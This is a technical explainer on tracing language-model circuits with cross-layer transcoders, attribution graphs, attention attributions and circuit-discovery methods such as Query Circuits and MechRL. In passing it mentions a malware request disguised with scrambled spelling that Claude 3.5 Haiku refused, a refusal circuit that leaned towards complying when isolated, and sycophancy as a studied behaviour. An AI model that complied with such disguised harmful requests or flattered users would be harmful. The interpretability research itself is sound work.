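A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed that path into features in layer 1. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer ℓ, and y(ℓ) is the MLP's output, the CLT computes

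a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The vector a(ℓ) holds the activations of the features at layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the CLT's approximation of y(ℓ). JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. A feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so it can contribute differently to each.

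Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², summed over all layers ℓ

L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh( c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i ), summed over all features i in all layers

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the sum behaves roughly like a count of active features. If the penalty left out the decoder length, training could lower it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

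The Anthropic team trained CLTs for an 18-layer research model called 18L and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have so many decoder vectors. With the same number of features, a CLT for an 18-layer model has about nine times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* estimates that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with five million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844. Once trained, a CLT can be used to trace any prompt. In one comparison, the average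 path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but they may skip steps that the original model takes.

### Replacement models, full and local

The replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs, while its attention layers run as usual. For 18L, the replacement model with the largest CLT ranked the same token first as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which 18L was wrong or more than 80% confident, so this figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text. The models disagree partly because errors accumulate. The CLT was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, errors from earlier layers change the residual stream that later layers receive.

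The replacement model predicts a different word from the original model half the time, so it doesn't reliably show why the original produced a particular word. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators in its normalisation steps, and the difference between each MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. The local replacement model keeps the attention patterns and denominators fixed at these values and adds the differences back as constant error terms.

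On that prompt, the replacement model's activations and logits match the original's exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. If every feature were useless, the error terms would account for the whole computation and the outputs would still match. Perturbation tests check separately whether the two models also react alike when something changes.

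### Why the edges are linear

Freezing these quantities removes most of the non-linear steps. With a fixed attention pattern, a head only adds up values from other positions with constant weights. With a fixed denominator, normalisation just multiplies by a constant. The CLT features bypass the MLPs' non-linear functions, and the error terms are constant. The only non-linear step left is the JumpReLU inside each feature, so the input to that step is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

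These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The graph has four kinds of node: active features at particular positions, the embeddings of the input tokens, error nodes, and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt. The virtual weight w(s→t) adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, either directly along the residual stream or through the OV matrices of attention heads. Suppose a feature on the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and a head at the last position puts half of its attention on that word. The head's OV matrix transforms the feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.6 with the target's encoder vector. This route contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. If the only other route, through another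 head, contributes −0.2, the edge weight is 1.0.

One backward pass from a target node gives the weights of all its incoming edges. Unlike the gradient estimates in edge attribution patching, these weights are exact, because every step between two nodes is linear. They are exact only for the local replacement model, because the original model's attention and normalisation would respond to a change in a node.

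For example, 18L completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for saying the first letter of each word in the right place. These in turn promote features for saying "DAG". Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already written.

### Influence, completeness and pruning

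Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important part, the program measures how strongly each node affects the output along all paths. It takes the absolute values of the edge weights and divides them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The resulting matrix A contains direct influences, A² contains the influences along two-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

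B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. When the graph includes several possible output tokens, the program averages their rows of B, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

In an example graph with one input token, one feature and one logit, the feature gets 75% of its input from the token and 25% from error node 1. The logit gets half of its input from the feature and half from error node 2.

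| Node | Calculation | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | direct | 0.5 |
| Error node 2 | direct | 0.5 |
| Token | 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Error node 1 | 0.25 × 0.5 | 0.125 |

All influence on the output starts at either a token or an error node. In this example, tokens contribute 0.375 of it and error nodes contribute 0.625. The token share is the replacement score, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines as the fraction of paths from embeddings to logits that run entirely through features. Completeness, a more lenient measure, is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings instead of errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. If the logit has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.5, completeness is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5, or about 0.58.

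The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, a two-step path retains 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence and a four-step path retains 0.8⁴ = 0.41. This helps explain why, for a prompt about telephone interviews in *Circuit Tracing*, the graphs from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Neither score is a share of the answer's probability. The program uses absolute values, so a feature that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it.

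To prune the graph, the program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, with a default of 98%. When it computes the scores again, the deleted nodes count as errors. For another acronym prompt, the researchers reported these results:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
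|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers chose the default thresholds by hand to make the graphs readable without losing too many important paths.

### From a graph to a tested hypothesis

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

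The researchers labelled each feature in the graph by looking at texts on which it was active, then grouped related features into supernodes. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote "say a capital" features. The two branches meet at "say Austin". Besides this two-step route, there is a shortcut from Dallas to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the two-step route was still only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each supernode in Haiku itself by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "capital", "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" changed little. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the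 prompt with words that weren't capitals.

They then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with California and Sacramento. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that weren't US states also worked, but some needed stronger activation.

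The changed answer is better evidence than the changes in other features. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so the experimenters compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. Within this range, the direct effects on other features automatically agree with the graph, so only effects after the range, including the final answer, can disagree with it. The swap does not show how much of the original "Austin" answer came through the state and how much through the shortcut.

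Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, reproduced the swap in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. This lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 0.303. In a second test, they suppressed features for Spanish while the model continued "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", and it switched to English.

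Such large multipliers are common in these experiments. *Circuit Tracing* notes that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, and suggests that the chosen features capture only part of the mechanism. Intervening this strongly on a group of features can therefore confirm what the group does while revealing little about how much it contributes in the normal run.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supported separate pathways for the last digit and the size, but the graph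 did not predict the exact answers.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, so they show what the method can find but not how often it will work.

### What the graphs leave out

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on "DAG". The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the heads attend. The graph can't show this because the attention patterns are fixed, so its edges include what a head copies from one position to another but not why it attended there.

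For some prompts, the main thing to explain is why the model attended where it did. Given "In what year did World War II end?" with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show why the model attended to that option instead of the other two, so it is missing the step in which the model identifies the right year.

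The graph also leaves out features that stay inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. This suppression helps explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, but the suppressed features don't appear in the graph. The Anthropic researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". To find this kind of mechanism, the analyst again needs a contrasting prompt and some idea of what to contrast.

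Error nodes are a third gap because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the features for refusal.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Layer TopK* that these errors are largest in the middle of the network. They trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With ten active features per token in every layer, the CLT left about 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15–19, and less than 4% in the last layer. *Circuit Tracing* also found many of the more abstract features in the middle layers, so a graph may be least complete in the part that most interests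 the analyst.

Zhuo and colleagues reduced the problem by pooling the feature budget across layers. For each token, their method keeps the 360 features with the largest outputs in the whole model. The CLT then used 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10–22 and an average of 0.9 in the last layer. Errors in layers 15–19 fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the average over all layers fell from 27.64% to 27.07%. A CLT with JumpReLU did worse, at 32.17%, even though it used 452 features per token. The pooled version also raised the completeness and replacement scores of the attribution graphs, but it still leaves more than a third of the variance in the hardest layers unexplained.

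### Explaining where attention goes

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention. A head's attention from position q to position k depends on a score, which it computes from the residual streams at the two positions:

score = x(q)ᵀ W_QK x(k)

The matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If SAEs rewrite both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position:

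score = Σ f_i(q) · f_j(k) · ( v_iᵀ W_QK v_j ) + terms for constants and errors

Here f is a feature's strength and v is its direction. Suppose a feature for multiple-choice questions has strength 2 at the final position, a "correct answer" feature has strength 3 on one option, and the head's matrix gives the pair a value of 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for that option. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them by size.

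An analyst also needs to know which heads to examine, and a CLT graph makes this hard. At each layer it crosses, information can pass through a head or continue along the residual stream. With twelve heads per layer, five layers allow 13⁵ = 371,293 routes between two positions in the network, even before counting the tokens a route could visit. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge can then pass through at most one head at a time, and the share that each head carries, called its head loading, is easy to calculate. But this graph has no transcoders to replace the MLPs, so edges through the MLPs are not linear and their weights may apply only to the prompt being studied.

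The new graphs showed what was missing from the multiple-choice example, where a fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B to the answer. These heads tended to attend to options with active "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers could change Haiku's answer by suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C. They still couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information arriving from other tokens.

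In another case, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. The researchers had guessed that the model would first retrieve the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

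QK attributions explain the score for one position at a time, but how much a head attends to a position also depends on the scores of the others. To understand why a head attended to one position, the analyst may have to check by hand what lowered the other scores. Redundancy among heads also makes tracing harder. To stop Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after a second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

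Other groups have tried replacing attention itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed Lorsa, a sparse network that imitates an attention layer much as a transcoder imitates an MLP (*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*). The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined Lorsa with transcoders in a "complete replacement model" for Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs have separate attention nodes, and selecting one shows the query and key features behind its attention (Neuronpedia, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*).

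A more drastic option is to change the language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how further training made GPT-2's attention sparse. To account for 90% of the attribution along an edge, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original. In one example, five heads carried a connection that took more than forty in the original model. However, the simpler circuit is the retrained model's, and the original may compute the same answer differently.

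### Tools for open models

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude's internal activations, so they need an open model, transcoders trained for it, and software to build the graphs. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues builds them from a prompt, without a dataset or a metric. It traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability, then prunes the graph and displays it. The user can label and group the nodes, and change feature activations to test an interpretation.

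In 2025 the library handled models with up to 14 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma 3 27B. Most are per-layer transcoders, but cross-layer transcoders exist for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. Long prompts remain difficult because longer text activates more features. By default, the library limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes.

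Hanna and colleagues left transcoder training to other software. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training CLTs. The library passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer, which builds the graphs. It divides the features among several GPUs and compresses the model's stored activations, which reduced them from about 20 terabytes to 4 in one training run. That run produced a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. It used 300 million tokens of text and took 17 hours on eight H100s.

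Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores are higher than those for 18L above, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the CLTs are better. When they trained a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, the results were unstable, so they continued to train on reconstruction error. Their graphs also keep attention patterns fixed.

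EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, have built their own versions of the method. According to Neuronpedia, these versions reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, though with some missing pieces and components that no one could interpret.

Reading the graphs is still slow. Tan, Kabir and colleagues note in *Circuit Oracle* that experts need hours to turn one into a useful finding about safety. They built a system of AI agents that follows paths through a graph to answer questions such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead automates the grouping step. Its program typically selects 200–700 features from 600–5,000 and merges related ones into supernodes. Its completeness and replacement scores count only the features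 it grouped, so they aren't comparable with the scores of a full graph.

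## Can a circuit be found without data for the task?

Attribution graphs explain an output without a task dataset, so they could be called zero-shot. In machine learning, "zero-shot" usually describes a model that performs a task without having seen examples of it. In work on circuits, it can mean four things, and in all four the analyst still supplies some data.

| What happens without task data | What the analyst still supplies |
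|---|---|
| A method finds a circuit for one prompt | The prompt, an output to explain and often an altered prompt |
| A search procedure trained on some behaviours runs unchanged on a new one | Prompt pairs and a metric for the new behaviour |
| A circuit found on one dataset accounts for behaviour on another | The first dataset, and test prompts from the second |
| A circuit works in a prompt that contains no examples of the task | Prompts with examples, used to find the circuit |

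### One circuit per question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. They search among the model's own heads and MLP layers, so they don't need a transcoder. Many of their questions come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. To make the altered prompt, they keep the four options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit should therefore show how the model relates the question to the options, but not how it reads a list of options.

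EAP-IG works poorly on single prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found from one prompt recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. On astronomy questions in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 386,713 edges, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez attribute the poor results to noisy gradients and to EAP-IG scoring each edge separately. Averaging over a dataset reduces the noise, but that isn't possible with a single prompt.

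Their remedy is Best-of-N sampling. For MMLU and ARC, a language model writes nine paraphrases of the question, and EAP-IG scores the edges separately for the original and each paraphrase, producing ten rankings. The program builds a circuit from each ranking, runs all ten circuits on the original question, and keeps the one whose output is closest to the full model's.

Because the usual faithfulness score, here called F, is unstable on single questions, Wu and Barez compare the circuits by normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), which measures how far F is from 1:

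NDF = 1 − min( |1 − F|, 1 )

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Three circuits for marketing questions show the difference. The first three columns give the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Full model, clean | Full model, corrupted | Circuit | F | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
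| 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

NDF stops a few extreme values from dominating an average, but it still divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted values. The circuit misses the model's value by 0.14 in the top row and by 1.09 in the bottom row, yet both rows score zero.

On MMLU, Best-of-N circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, had an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges to reach the same score. Best-of-N also beat plain EAP-IG on ARC Challenge. In Llama 3 8B, circuits with 0.3% of the edges reached an NDF of 0.4 on the astronomy questions. Averaging the ten sets of scores was no better than using the original question alone, so the gain comes from trying several circuits and choosing one.

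Choosing the best of ten circuits raises the score by itself, because the program uses the same measure on the same question both to select a circuit and to report its score. Wu and Barez also took the best of ten random circuits, and its score stayed near 0.2 on the astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Selection alone can't explain a score of 0.6. But a circuit for one question doesn't come with a dataset of new prompts to test it on, as a task circuit does.

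The circuits for single IOI prompts do resemble the circuit for the whole task, sharing between 30% and 50% of their edges with it. For one prompt, the researchers compared seven circuits of 500 edges each, one found from the dataset, one from the prompt and one from each of five paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. The other edges may be specific to the prompt, or they may be noise.

Higher-scoring circuits were also more useful for editing. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly favoured the stereotypical gender and used SAEs to find gender-related features in each circuit. Setting these features to zero reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the highest-scoring circuits and by 0.23 for the lowest-scoring ones.

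### Finding a circuit from clean prompts only

Query circuits need no task dataset, but they do need an altered prompt. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen discovery methods. Eleven require pairs of clean and altered prompts. The other two, IBCircuit and CD-T, need a dataset of clean prompts but no altered ones.

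IBCircuit learns a mask over the model's components by minimising

α · L_task + β · L_IB

The task loss L_task keeps the masked model good at the task, and L_IB penalises masks that let through more information than necessary. The constants α and β balance the two. CD-T uses no training or gradients. It splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part, carries both through the later layers, and measures how much of the relevant part reaches the output.

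Seth and colleagues compared these methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. For the patching score, they replaced the activations of components outside the circuit with those from altered prompts. For the ablation score, they set those components to zero. The last column shows the share of 15 well-known IOI heads that are among each method's top 15 components.

| Method | Altered prompts needed | Patching score | Ablation score | Known heads found |
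|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | Yes | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| IBCircuit | No | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | No | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |

These circuits keep about 70% of the model's components, so a high score is easier to reach than with a sparse circuit. CD-T's top fifteen components include all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, so the ranking reveals little about how the model picks a name.

Clean-only methods are most helpful when good pairs are hard to write. On a dataset of 334 prompts about refusing harmful requests, CircuitKIT had to discard 69 pairs because the two prompts differed in length, while IBCircuit used all 334 clean prompts. With only IBCircuit's circuit active, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the correct response an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model.

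The circuit found with paired prompts recovered 85% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests under patching, but scored −2.61 when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. The isolated circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests. NDF would be 0 for this reversal, the same as for a circuit with no effect.

Leaving out the altered prompts also changes what the circuit explains, because the contrast with them defines the behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) tested how much the choice of contrasting prompts matters by replacing them while keeping the target prompts fixed in Gemma 2 2B. It reports that in one task, switching to unrelated web text reduced the edge overlap with the original circuit to 0.07, where 1 means identical. The two circuits still produced fairly similar steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations to change the model's behaviour.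 For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the method found nothing usable unless the contrasting prompts had the same multiple-choice format as the target prompts.

### A search policy that carries over to new behaviours

All these methods start afresh for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy, a small neural network that decides which edges of GPT-2 small to remove. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut every edge that leaves one component, or stop. After each cut the program runs the model and computes

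f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model, and KL_cut is the divergence with all edges removed. The reward for each step is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

Here k is the number of edges remaining in the circuit, out of K = 3,000 candidates. The first part of the formula rewards smaller circuits. The second is a large penalty that applies only when f falls below the target τ.

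Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours: four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. Khadka then froze the policy and used it to search for circuits for seven other behaviours. In a further experiment, Khadka trained the policy for eighty more iterations on each new behaviour. The table also gives the smallest circuit ACDC found with f of at least 0.9.

| New behaviour | Edges, frozen policy | Edges after 80 iterations | f after 80 iterations | Edges, ACDC |
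|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 | 0.995 | 67 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 | 0.937 | 163 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 | 0.957 | 103 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 | 0.920 | 108 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 | 0.943 | 155 |
| Country and capital | 753 | 650 | 0.892 | 113 (f only 0.72) |
| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 | 0.933 | 217 |

The extra training raised f from 0.826 to 0.920 on the simple syllogism and from 0.847 to 0.943 on the opposite syllogism. On gendered pronouns, the frozen policy had already reached 0.997. Most circuits shrank only a little.

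The faithfulness scores are weak evidence of transfer because EAP-IG had already selected the 3,000 candidate edges, and almost any large subset of them reproduces the behaviour. Circuit size is more informative. After 200 iterations on a new behaviour, a policy trained from scratch produced circuits typically 1.65 times as large as those the pretrained policy produced after 80 iterations, so the pretrained policy had learned something general about pruning.

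"Zero-shot" here means that the policy's weights don't change. Each new behaviour still requires twenty pairs of clean and altered prompts, a metric and an EAP-IG ranking. Khadka doesn't claim to save compute. Training took about 600,000 forward passes, and each search takes about 2,500, compared with an average of 6,600 for ACDC on the seven new behaviours. At that rate, the policy would need roughly 150 behaviours before its total passes, including training, fell below ACDC's, and ACDC's circuits would still be smaller. The eighty extra iterations add about 40,000 passes per behaviour, which is more than ACDC needs. So far the policy has worked only on GPT-2 small, and the full graph of a larger model would give it far more edges to choose from.

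### Testing a circuit on other versions of the task

A task circuit could be reused without new data if it also explained prompts unlike those used to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on four tasks. They wrote 32 variants that changed the prompts' syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task. One variant of IOI, for example, has three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested it on other variants in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise.

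Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of task variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for seven. One task was entity binding, with prompts such as "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the". In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Faithfulness fell gradually as the positions grew further apart. Circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in all nine pairs.

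When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the two tasks may still share a mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. Adding three numbers may use everything that adding two does and something more. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, all from IOI or entity binding, are better evidence of different mechanisms.

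Pooling such prompts can hide the difference. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks. Its edges suggest that it contains two mechanisms, since 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 28% in both. Nothing in its scores suggests this, so an analyst who had treated the mixture as one task could have spent a long time looking for a single algorithm behind it.

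### Which parts recur, and for which tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much circuits vary between prompts and between tasks. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores, and each task's circuit as the components that appear in at least half of its prompt circuits.

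They measured consistency as the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. The median share was 88.6% when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were individual MLP neurons.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on every task. If accuracy on addition falls by 60 points when the addition circuit is ablated, and by an average of 40 points when the other tasks' circuits are ablated, the specificity gap is 20 points. The average gap was 0.7 points for circuits made of heads and MLP layers, so ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy barely more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits made of neurons, the average gap was 29.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers.

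Coarse circuits recur across prompts partly because they contain parts the model needs for nearly every task. This is compatible with the failed transfers Rai and colleagues observed, because ablating a circuit tests whether a task needs its components, while running the circuit alone tests whether they are enough. Removing a shared MLP layer can damage two tasks even if the circuit for one leaves out connections the other needs.

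In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so they lacked the consistency of circuits made of large components. If this holds for other models and dictionaries, a short list of features may describe one prompt well but miss most of what the model uses on the next prompt.

### Between a prompt and a task

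Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. They compute EAP-IG scores for each prompt, record which edges account for 99% of the total, and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets of edges. An ordinary discovery method then finds one circuit per group.

When the dataset mixed different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The program also largely separated the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, although the researchers had set the number of groups. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits clearly specialised in different variants, while random grouping produced a visible boundary in only two. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The groups are best treated as hypotheses, and the method doesn't yet show which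 circuit should explain a new prompt.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work in the opposite order, tracing each prompt first and comparing the circuits afterwards. Their method, ACC++, needs one forward pass and no altered prompts, patching or replacement model. For every head, it breaks the matrix that determines attention into pairs of directions:

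W_QK = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction at the attending position, each v is the matching direction at the attended position, and σ is the strength of the pair. The program measures what every earlier component writes along these directions and removes the most influential contributions until the head's attention to the chosen word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges. The program starts from the components that directly affect the answer and repeats this for every head it reaches.

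On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. One name mover head appeared in both clusters but received different information in each. Several earlier heads had marked the answer as the second item of a pair when it was the second name, but the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure when the answer was the first name. In Pythia 160M, the circuits clustered by prompt wording instead.

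Franco and colleagues describe a cluster using the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. This circuit comes from a real prompt, whereas an average of the circuits may match none of them. However, ACC++ explains only why heads attend where they do, and can't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a particular signal. Language models also wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals. By the researchers' statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

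Whether to use a task circuit or a prompt circuit depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst studying why a model answered one medical question wrongly needs a circuit for that prompt, because a task circuit may leave out what was unusual about the case. But the prompt circuit is a poor basis for claims about other medical questions or for editing the model's general behaviour. A task circuit is better for those purposes, provided it also works on new wordings and removing it does less damage to other tasks. If it fails on some wordings, clustering may show where to divide the data.

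### A circuit that works before the first example

Language models can pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, asked whether the circuit for such a rule is already usable when the prompt contains no examples. The prompts are groups of three arbitrary words. The third word repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule.

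Earlier researchers had found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent the words by their roles in the pattern, induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads turn that role back into a word. In Gemma 2 2B, the leading heads were mostly the same with one example as with ten, but the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold. Accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 99%.

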